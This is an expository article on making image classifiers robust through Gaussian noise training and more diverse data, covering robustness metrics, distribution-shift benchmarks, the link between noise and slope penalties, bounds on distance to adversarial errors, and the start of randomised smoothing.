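# Training with noise and diverse data to make machine learning models robust

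## Noise, diversity, and how worst-case performance is measured

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. An image classifier, for instance, contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them gradually until the program correctly labels most of a large collection of labelled photographs. Such a classifier often does well on similar new photographs but much worse on photographs taken with a different camera or deliberately altered to cause a mistake. Robustness is the extent to which a model's accuracy survives such changes. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) point out in *Machine Learning Robustness* that somebody has to specify which changes count and how much loss of performance is tolerable, and that the tolerance is far smaller for a system that supports clinical decisions than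 for a spam filter.

Engineers try to make models more robust by changing the training data in two common ways. In data augmentation, they add noise or make other changes to copies of existing examples, keep the original labels, and train the model on the altered copies. They can also collect more varied examples. Whether either method works depends a good deal on the kind of noise or diversity and on how they score the result.

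### Training minimises an average

Write each training example as a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y the correct label. A loss function ℓ gives a large number when the model's prediction for x is far from y and a small one when it is close. The usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation, picks the parameters θ with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

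The statistical justification is that an average over many examples comes close to the average over the whole population, called the training distribution, if the examples are independent random draws from it. Researchers check this on a test set, which consists of further draws not used in training. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and all other data are called out-of-distribution.

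The formula contains no term for out-of-distribution inputs. Two models can give the same outputs on every training photograph but different outputs on every foggy one, and the procedure provides no basis for choosing between them. Good performance in fog then depends on luck or on which solutions the network's design makes more likely.

Minimising average loss can also favour shortcuts. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The people paid to write the training sentences often used words like "never" to write contradictions, so a model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction gets a low average loss. It then fails on contradictions that lack the word. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called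 a spurious feature.

### Three things called noise

Noise in this subject is mostly noise that engineers add on purpose. In Gaussian noise training, they add an independent random number to every input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.50 ends up between 0.40 and 0.60 about two-thirds of the time. The image keeps its original label, which is still correct because slight graininess doesn't change what the image shows.

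People also use "noise" to mean wrong labels, where the input is fine but the answer given for it is false. Even careful datasets contain some. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the organisers of the main image-recognition contest checked 1,500 of their test images by hand and found 5 labelling errors. Some research datasets have enough wrong labels that *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original and a relabelled version of a popular set of bird pictures.

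Ben Braiek and Khomh describe two kinds of bias that make data poor in quality: measurement bias, where a device distorts its readings in one direction, and sampling bias, where the chosen examples do not represent the real population. Gaussian noise has mean zero, so it tends to cancel out over many examples, but measurement bias does not. If a scanner makes every image slightly too dark, a thousand more scans from it will have the same error.

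### Four things called diversity

"More diverse data" can mean more examples from the same population. These give a better estimate of the same average, but a set of daytime photographs made ten times larger may still contain none taken at night. The phrase can also mean more kinds of alteration, such as blur and rotation as well as noise, which makes the altered copies more varied but doesn't change the underlying photographs.

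Diversity can also mean more domains. A domain is one source or setting of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a website. A dataset can have many examples but few domains. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets from real applications, includes 455,954 tissue images from 5 hospitals for recognising tumours and 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras. The wildlife set has less than half as many examples as the tumour set but about sixty-five times as many domains.

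Finally, diversity can mean better balance between groups already in the data. Sagawa and colleagues used a set of 162,770 celebrity portraits in which only 1,387 show blond men. A developer could add more portraits of blond men, or give the existing ones more weight, without using a new source. A claim that diversity helped is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of diversity changed, and in practice several often change at once.

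### Shifts, and the test sets that recur

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) divide shifts into two types in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In a synthetic shift, someone alters existing examples, for instance by blurring them with software. In a natural shift, the examples are unaltered, and the difference comes from where, when or how people collected them. Researchers can easily create and precisely control synthetic shifts, but natural shifts are closer to what a deployed system encounters. A model that performs well under one type may not perform well under the other.

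Most of the evidence comes from a few image datasets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual contest version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs. Researchers generally report an ImageNet model's accuracy on the validation photographs, and this is its "standard accuracy".

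*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a synthetic shift made by applying 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to the ImageNet validation photographs. These corruptions, such as the Gaussian noise that appears in low light, motion blur, frost on the lens, fog, and heavy JPEG compression, are not chosen by an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on them, because the benchmark was meant to test models on corruptions absent from their training data.

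ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet test models on natural shifts. For ImageNetV2, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They weren't trying to make the test harder, but the accuracy of the models of the day fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. ObjectNet is harder by design. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to pose household objects in their own homes, with the rotation, background and viewpoint chosen at random. The dataset has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet, and no training set. The performance of models from 2012 to 2018 fell by 40 to 45% on it.

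These collections are old, but researchers still use them. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of a model that matches images with text, uses ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C.

### How large a change an attacker may make

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change, which is usually measured in one of two ways. The L2 norm measures the overall change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

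Suppose an input has three values, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90, and an attacker turns them into 0.53, 0.16 and 0.90. The changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0, so their L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05 and their L∞ norm is 0.04. With three values, the two measures hardly differ.

For images, the L∞ and L2 norms allow very different changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant models, uses budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An attacker who changes every one of them by 8/255, about 0.031, stays within the L∞ budget, but the L2 norm of that change is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget could instead change a single value by 0.5, half its range,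 which the L∞ budget forbids. A claim of resistance to attack is therefore incomplete unless it gives both the norm and the budget, ε.

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. As Croce and colleagues explain, finding the true worst-case share means ruling out every permitted perturbation, which is computationally intractable in general, so testers search for a perturbation that causes an error and count the inputs where the search fails. A weak attack can miss such perturbations, so adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and tends to overstate it. Some methods instead prove that no change within a certain distance of an input, called the certified radius, can alter the prediction. These proofs give a lower bound, often a low one, on worst-case accuracy.

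### Three meanings of "worst case"

People who write about worst-case performance may have any of three things in mind.

One measure of worst-case performance is accuracy under the worst perturbation of each input. This is the share of pairs (x, y) for which the classifier f satisfies f(x + δ) = y for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Robustness to corruptions is normally measured as an average instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as the expected accuracy over corruptions as they occur in the world.

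Another is the worst group. Split the population into groups g, each with its own distribution P_g. Sagawa and colleagues define the worst-group risk as

R(θ) = max over g of E[ℓ(θ; (x, y))], with (x, y) drawn from P_g

and worst-group accuracy is the matching figure for accuracy, the lowest that any group gets. Their best-known illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing cut-out photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. Waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature. Of the 4,795 training pictures only 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard network in 2019 got 97.3% right on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

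The last measure is performance on the worst domain. Koh and colleagues report that a model identifying land use from satellite photographs was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. Regions in the training data behave much like groups, so the same maximum makes sense for them. But a domain can also be new, like a hospital that contributed no training data. For new domains, Koh and colleagues typically use average error, but *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) argues that predictors with good averages can do quite badly on large subsets of the possible domains. With any formula, researchers can report the worst result only among the hospitals they have tested, and an untested hospital could be worse.

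None of the three implies another. A classifier could withstand every perturbation up to 8/255 and still name birds by their backgrounds.

### What an average conceals

A model with 85% accuracy on each of nine corruptions and 35% on a tenth has an average accuracy of (9 × 85 + 35)/10 = 80%, the same as a model with 80% on all ten. If the tenth corruption is fog, the first model is much less suitable for a car, because it gets 65% of foggy images wrong, compared with 20% for the second.

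Published averages can also hide poor worst-case performance, though usually to a lesser degree. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and then take the mean. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had a mean of 76.7%, with results ranging from 57% for altered brightness to 89% for simulated frosted glass. More recent averages over domains have the same problem. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) tests fake-news detectors and reports one that averages 88.65%, with 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science. Two others have nearly equal averages of 91.58% and 91.63%, but score 86.96% and 89.66% on their worst topics.

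Average accuracy usually weights each group by its size. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. With those weights, a model that misclassified all of them would lose 1.2 points of average accuracy, which a reader could easily attribute to chance.

Researchers can report the worst score next to the average. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) goes further and ranks models by their performance in the worst of eight fault scenarios, so that a good average cannot hide a severe failure. However, the worst group is often the smallest, so its score is based on few examples and varies more from one test to the next.

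### Effective and relative robustness

Even a fair score on shifted data can be misleading when used to compare the robustness of two models. Taori and colleagues give an example in which model A has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B has 90% and 76%. Model B scores one point higher on the shifted data, but it seems odd to call it more robust, since its accuracy fell by 14 points and model A's fell by 5.

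Standard accuracy confounds comparisons of robustness because most things that improve a model on ordinary photographs, such as a larger network, also improve it on unusual ones. A new technique may therefore raise accuracy under shift without addressing the shift specifically. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on changes of gradually increasing strength, found that larger models were more robust partly because their in-distribution accuracy was higher.

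Taori and colleagues therefore ask how far a model exceeds what its standard accuracy would predict. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that ordinary models reach when their standard accuracy is x. Effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

To get β, they plotted the standard and shifted accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models against each other, rescaled both axes with the logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitted a straight line. An ordinary model lies on the line and has ρ = 0.

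Calculating ρ for the models in the example requires a fitted line. Recht and colleagues had earlier fitted a simpler one for ImageNetV2, without the rescaling: expected new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points. If the shifted test in the example behaved like ImageNetV2, a model at 80% should reach 68.6% and a model at 90% should reach 79.7%. Model A would then have ρ = 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points, and model B would have ρ = 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points. Comparing raw drops is not quite good enough, because the line's slope is above 1 and more accurate ordinary models therefore lose slightly less (10.3 points at 90%, against 11.4 at 80%).

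A high ρ alone is no reason to use a technique, since a technique can raise ρ by making a model worse at everything and only a little worse on shifted data. For this reason Taori and colleagues add relative robustness. If f′ is the model f after the technique, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose the original model f has 80% accuracy on standard data and 68.6% on shifted data, exactly on the line, and f′ has 70% and 62%. The line predicts 57.5% on shifted data for f′, so f′ beats the prediction by 4.5 points (ρ(f′) = +4.5). But it is 6.6 points less accurate than f on that data (τ(f′) = −6.6), so the original model is the better choice there. A useful technique needs both ρ and τ to be positive.

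Not every paper uses "effective robustness" to mean ρ. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses it for shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy, which would give 0.94 for model A and 0.84 for model B and involves no baseline of ordinary models. ρ also depends on the choice of standard test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a large collection of Flickr photographs. The YFCC models appeared to have greater effective robustness when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models did when the test set was drawn from YFCC. Each kind of model scores lower on a standard test drawn from the other's training source, so the line predicts a lower shifted accuracy for it, which the model then exceeds. The measure is most reliable for comparing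 models with the same training data, which limits its use in judging whether different training data would help.

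## What random input noise does to a model, and how far it holds off an attacker

Adding Gaussian noise is about the simplest change an engineer can make to training data, and its theory is unusually complete. Training with small noise pushes a model towards outputs that change slowly as the input changes, which helps a little against an attacker. The protection is limited because noise spreads over thousands of directions at once, while an attacker needs only the one that most easily causes an error. A model can therefore classify 99% of the noisy copies of a picture correctly and still fail on a change more than twenty times smaller than the noise.

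### Small noise penalises steep outputs

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the noise does to the quantity that training minimises. Take a network with a single numerical output f(x) and the squared-error loss ½(f(x) − y)². Before each training step, add to the input a noise vector ξ whose components have mean zero, variance η² and no correlation with each other (so η is the σ of Gaussian noise training). If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the output at the noisy input:

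f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Write r = f(x) − y for the error on the clean input. Putting the expansion into the loss, and dropping every term with three or more factors of ξ, leaves

½r² + r Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½(Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ)² + ½r Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Now average over the noise. The term with a single ξᵢ vanishes, because ξᵢ has mean zero. In the last two terms, the average of ξᵢξⱼ is η² when i = j and zero otherwise, so

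average noisy loss ≈ ½r² + (η²/2) Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (η²/2) r Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

(Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ in the last term. It looks like a slip, and it does no harm, because the term is about to drop out.)

The formula starts with the ordinary loss and adds a penalty on the squared slopes of the output. With η = 0.1, an output that rises by 3 per unit change in one pixel adds 0.045, while one that rises by 1 adds only 0.005. The last term multiplies the error by the curvature of the output. This product has no lower bound, so a program that minimised the formula directly could reduce it without limit.

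Bishop's main step was to show that the curvature term becomes negligible at the minimum. Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error outputs the average label at each x. With a little noise, the best function differs from that average by an amount proportional to η², so the average of r over the labels at x is also proportional to η². The curvature term already has a factor of η², so it shrinks to order η⁴. Individual errors can still be large. If 70% of the examples at some x have label 1 and 30% have label 0, the best output without noise is 0.7 and the errors are −0.3 and +0.7, but their weighted average is zero.

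To order η², then, training with noise finds the same function as training without noise on

average of ½(f(x) − y)² + (η²/2) × average of Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Penalising a function's derivatives is called Tikhonov regularisation, hence the paper's title. For small η, training with noise gives the same result as minimising this expression directly without noise, or training normally and then correcting the weights once.

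Classifiers usually use a different loss, cross-entropy, which is large for confident wrong answers. For a two-class model whose output f is a probability, Bishop found the same penalty with each squared slope divided by f(1 − f). Most such models compute f by applying the logistic function to a raw score a, which makes the slope of f equal to f(1 − f) times the slope of a. The penalty then becomes (η²/2) f(1 − f) Σᵢ (∂a/∂xᵢ)². The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 when f is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the model gives either class a probability of 99%, so small noise smooths the model mostly around examples it classifies with low confidence.

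### Where the result stops holding, and what later theory adds

The derivation needs small noise, plenty of data and a flexible model, and practice often violates all of these conditions.

With large noise, the discarded terms matter. For squared error, the exact best output at a noisy input z is the average of the examples' labels, weighted by how likely each example was to have produced z. When the noise is small compared with the gaps between examples, this average is close to the original labels. Once σ is comparable to the distance between examples of different classes, the average blends their labels. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports results consistent with this for CIFAR-10 models. Adding noise to as few as 5% of the training images substantially cut the loss on noisy test images. But noise with σ = 0.5, half the full brightness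 range, raised the loss on clean images, and the increase was larger when more of the training images were noisy.

Limited data is a problem because Bishop averages over many labels at each x, while a real dataset usually has one label per image. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) derive the slope penalty for a finite dataset by assuming instead that the model fits every training label, which makes each r close to zero. Large networks often do fit their training labels this closely, though not early in training. A model too simple to fit even the average label keeps some average error everywhere, so the curvature term remains and can help or hurt.

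Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, tested how much of the effect of noise the slope penalty captures in actual networks. They added noise to the input and to every internal layer except the last. For squared error, the main effect is again a penalty on squared slopes, here those of the output with respect to each layer's values. The remainder is made of higher derivatives. In 250 newly initialised six-layer networks, the penalty exceeded the remainder at every noise variance they tried, from 0.1 to 4. When they trained networks with the explicit penalty instead of noise, the test loss followed nearly the same course as with noise. They also describe the penalty in terms of frequency. A wave of frequency ω has slopes proportional to ω, so the penalty on it grows as ω², and noise mainly removes rapid wiggles from the network's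 function.

In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) drop the small-noise assumption but study a much simpler model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights F, so that training adjusts only the final weights w. When the dataset and the network are both very large and each example has many noisy copies, training on the copies is equivalent to training on clean inputs with a modified activation function (the fixed nonlinear step inside the network) and an added penalty ½wᵀRw. Here R = aFᵀF + bI, where I is the identity matrix and a and b depend on the noise level and the activation function. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and relies on a conjecture that they support with simulations.

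Their analysis also covers a small number of copies, as when an engineer stores noisy images on disk. In this model the test error peaks when the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. That happens at about n hidden units without noise and about ℓn with ℓ noisy copies per example, so networks below that size do better. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) extends this kind of analysis from noise to any alteration of the data, for networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. Its formula for the test error uses only the alterations' first- and second-order statistics, roughly their average and how they vary together. In that setting, two kinds of augmentation with the same statistics should give the same test error even if the altered pictures look nothing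 alike.

Most of the noise also points in directions where no real image lies. Jacobsen and colleagues make the common assumption that natural data lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. If CIFAR-10 pictures had, say, 30 degrees of freedom, only about 1% of a noise vector's squared length would lie along their surface in the space of 3,072 pixel values. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore project the noise onto the surface, which penalises only slopes along it. On strongly curved artificial surfaces in three dimensions, models trained this way predicted new points better than models trained with ordinary noise. This seems a poor fit for security, however, because an attacker can leave the surface, and ordinary noise at least penalises the slopes that lead away from it.

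### A linear example with two identical features

A small example shows which attacks the slope penalty helps against. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ both equal y, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Without noise, any two weights that sum to 1 give perfect predictions, so the training loss is the same for (½, ½), (1, 0) and even (3, −2).

Independent noise of variance η² on each feature changes the average squared error to

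(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + η²(w₁² + w₂²)

This is exact for any amount of noise, since a linear function has no curvature. By symmetry the best weights are equal. Setting the derivative of (2w − 1)² + 2η²w² to zero gives 4(2w − 1) + 4η²w = 0, so

w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + η²)

With η = 0.1, each weight is 0.4975. The noise adds η² to the diagonal of the inputs' covariance matrix. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) applies the same change to neural networks, where it affects which components dominate the gradient used to update the weights.

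An attacker with an L2 budget of ε does the most damage by changing the features in proportion to their weights, which moves the output by ε√(w₁² + w₂²). With the weights (1, 0), the output moves by ε. With the noise-trained weights, it moves by √2 ε/(2 + η²), which is about 0.71ε when η is small, or nearly 30% less.

An attacker with an L∞ budget can change both features by the full ε, which moves the output by up to ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). This is again ε for the weights (1, 0) and 0.995ε for the noise-trained weights with η = 0.1, so spreading the weight over two features reduces the change very little. With m identical features, the largest change in the output would fall to about ε/√m under an L2 budget but stay near ε under an L∞ budget.

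More noise does not solve this problem. With η = 1, the weights are ⅓ each and the worst L∞ change is only 0.67ε, but the prediction has also shrunk to two-thirds of its proper size, so an attacker can flip its sign as easily as before. Noise training still helps somewhat against L∞ attacks because it rules out weights that cancel each other, such as (3, −2), for which the worst changes would be 3.6ε in L2 and 5ε in L∞.

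### How far away the nearest error lies

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how close to a clean image we should expect a classifier's nearest error to be if the classifier misclassifies a share μ of the image's noisy copies.

For a linear classifier the answer is exact. Its decision boundary is a flat plane (a hyperplane, in more than three dimensions), and it errs on everything beyond the plane, which is called a half-space. Let d be the L2 distance from the clean image to the plane. Of all the directions in which Gaussian noise can move the image, only the one perpendicular to the plane matters, and the noise in that single direction is a normal random number with standard deviation σ. The model errs when this number exceeds d, so μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is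 below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so d, the distance to the nearest error, is 0.23. The formula for d doesn't include the number of pixels, but the length of the noise depends on it, since a typical noise vector with n components has length σ√n. In three dimensions that length is 0.17, which is less than d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it is 5.54. A model can therefore be right on 99% of noisy copies at about that distance from the original and still have an error only 0.23 away.

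Reducing the error rate in noise moves the nearest error outwards very slowly. For a linear classifier and σ = 0.1:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error (L2) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in 3.5 million | 0.50 |
| about 10⁻²³ | 1.00 |

A linear model would have to match the fourth row to withstand an L2 perturbation of 0.5, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The last row can't be tested directly, because someone who classified a billion noisy copies every second would wait about four million years for a single error.

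### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues turned to a theorem that holds for any classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let E be the set of inputs on which the model errs, let x be a noisy copy of an image, and let μ be the probability that x lands in E. Then for every distance t,

P(x lies within t of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ)

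Setting t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side Φ(0) = ½. So if μ is below ½, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same expression as before. A half-space reaches the limit exactly, so among all models with a given error rate in noise, those whose errors form a half-space keep noisy images farthest from error.

The theorem concerns noisy images, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. A hypothetical model could misclassify every point more than 5.71 from a certain CIFAR-10 image and no point closer. With noise of σ = 0.1, it would misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies, as the linear model does, but the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, compared with 0.23 for the linear model. The theorem still holds, because a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image and so about 0.17 from an error. Nobody expects a real network to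 behave like this, but the theorem alone can't rule it out.

A low error rate in noise also doesn't prove that a model is safe. A thin region of errors could lie right beside the clean image, and random noise would almost never hit it. The inequality gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, but a guarantee requires a lower limit. Other methods provide one, called a certified radius, by taking the model's most common prediction over many noisy copies of the image.

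### How real networks compare with the formula

Ford and colleagues tested whether the half-space formula describes clean images. For each test image, they estimated the σ at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and keeps the total change within a set limit. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be at a distance of 2.33 times that σ. For most images, PGD found an error near that distance, in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and with or without noise training. In five models, the median distance from a noisy image to an error was also close to the maximum the inequality allows.

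So the distances at which attacks succeed are about as small as the error rates in noise suggest, though the fit is only approximate for individual images. One ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which could target any wrong class, found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur.

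Noise training and adversarial training (which trains on perturbations found by an attack) both increased the amount of noise a CIFAR-10 model could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained model did better under direct attack, and Ford and colleagues call the gain from noise training moderate. The adversarially trained model also departed furthest from the linear formula, with its nearest error farther away than the formula predicts. Training can apparently bend the boundary away from the image, so the formula won't necessarily hold for every model.

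MNIST, a set of small black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, is a clear exception. An adversarially trained MNIST model that resisted small perturbations was less accurate in noise than an ordinary model, scoring 78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a trick that works on digits, where a network can erase any small change by rounding each pixel to black or white.

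The other difficulty is that noise training doesn't bring the error rate in noise anywhere near zero. Ford and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels and tested each version at the level it had trained on:

| σ in training and testing | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

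At σ = 0.15 the network is nearly perfect on noisy versions of its training images but wrong on more than a fifth of noisy test images. It has learned to recognise those 50,000 pictures through noise, rather than frogs and trucks in general. Unlimited fresh noise evidently can't replace more pictures. On ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images, the gap is smaller even at the much larger σ of 0.4, with accuracy on noisy images of 78.3% in training and 65.2% in testing. Accuracy on clean photographs falls only from 75.9% to 74.2%.

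Averages also don't show how many images remain vulnerable. For about 40% of test images, a CIFAR-10 model trained and tested at σ = 0.1 misclassified at least 0.1% of noisy copies. By the half-space formula, each of those images would have an error within a distance of 0.31.

### Gaussian noise as a defence

Noise had looked more promising before these results. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed training on ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, and using an activation function that caps large values inside the network. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a model in only a few directions, usually one per example, while noise covers many and takes almost no computation to generate.

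The measurements fit the theory. On MNIST, noise training cut the average slope of the loss from 0.0609 to 0.0244. It also raised accuracy against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. With attack images made on a different, undefended network, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.0%. Against images from a stronger attack, also made on the other network, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.6%.

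Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who devised the stronger attack, soon used it on the defended network itself. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), they searched over many steps for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and succeeded on 100% of images. Noise training had increased the average change they needed from 2.04 to 2.66 on MNIST (30%) and from 0.56 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10 (18%). This increase is real, and roughly what one might expect from a modest slope penalty, but the altered images were no easier for a person to spot than before.

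Noise training stayed in use anyway. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), a software library for testing and defending models, includes Gaussian data augmentation among its ready-made defences. Ford and colleagues suggest also using noise as a quick check on other defences. Several published methods, such as compressing the image or resizing it at random, had seemed to work only because they gave attacks no usable gradient, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check can also mislead, since the MNIST model resisted small perturbations but would have failed it.

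Tests from 2026 use better attacks and often keep the noise switched on when the model is in use, which creates a new way to overestimate the defence. Random noise makes the gradient that an attacker follows random too, so an ordinary attack can fail for want of a clear direction. A better attack averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with a small standard network:

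| | No defence | Noise in training and use |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.5% | 68.5% |
| L∞ attack, budget about 8/255 | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| L∞ attack that averages over the noise | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| L2 attack, budget 0.51 | 1.3% | 49.6% |

Averaging removed more than half of the apparent L∞ robustness. The much higher L2 figure agrees with the linear example, although part of the gap exists because the L∞ budget allows larger perturbations.

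The directions in which noise varies also affect robustness. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They recorded how attacks changed the values in a network's second layer, then retrained the later layers with noise that varied most in those same directions. At an attack strength of 0.10, accuracy was 54% with this noise and 26% with equally strong noise that had no preferred direction. Plain noise on the input, with σ = 0.45, did about as well as the structured noise against weak and moderate attacks but worse against strong ones. The drop that Stalder and colleagues found is a reason to treat all such figures with some caution unless the attack averages over the noise.

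Noise may be more useful as an addition to adversarial training than on its own. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests a Gaussian-noise penalty (σ = 0.2) when training CIFAR-10 models against L2 attacks. In the best setting, the penalty raised accuracy under L∞ attacks, which the models had not trained on, from 7.6% to 16.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. But the share of images classified correctly under all dozen attack types tested rose only from 0.5% to 1.8%.

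Stalder and colleagues added noise and an edge-preserving blur to adversarially trained networks, during both training and use. They tested the networks with the L∞ version of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A medium-sized network's accuracy under attack rose from 61.6% to 69.6%, or to 67.2% when the attack averaged over the noise. The largest network they compared had a published accuracy of 71.4% without the noise and blur. Their version reached 74.3%, or 73.0% with averaging, using a third as much synthetic training data. They suspect that large networks trained for a long time may already learn something like the filtering.

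## Guarantees from voting over noisy copies of an input

Noise training tends to push a model's errors farther away, but it doesn't establish a distance within which every attack must fail. Randomised smoothing does. The user adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If f is the trained model, or base classifier, the vote defines a new, smoothed classifier:

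g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ξ) = c), where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

An attacker can fool f by finding one point where it errs, but fooling g requires changing the majority vote over noisy copies of x. A small change to x shifts the distribution of those copies only slightly. If σ = 0.5, moving x by an L2 distance of 0.1 leaves the old and new distributions sharing 92% of their probability, so each class's share of the vote can change by at most 8 percentage points, for any f.

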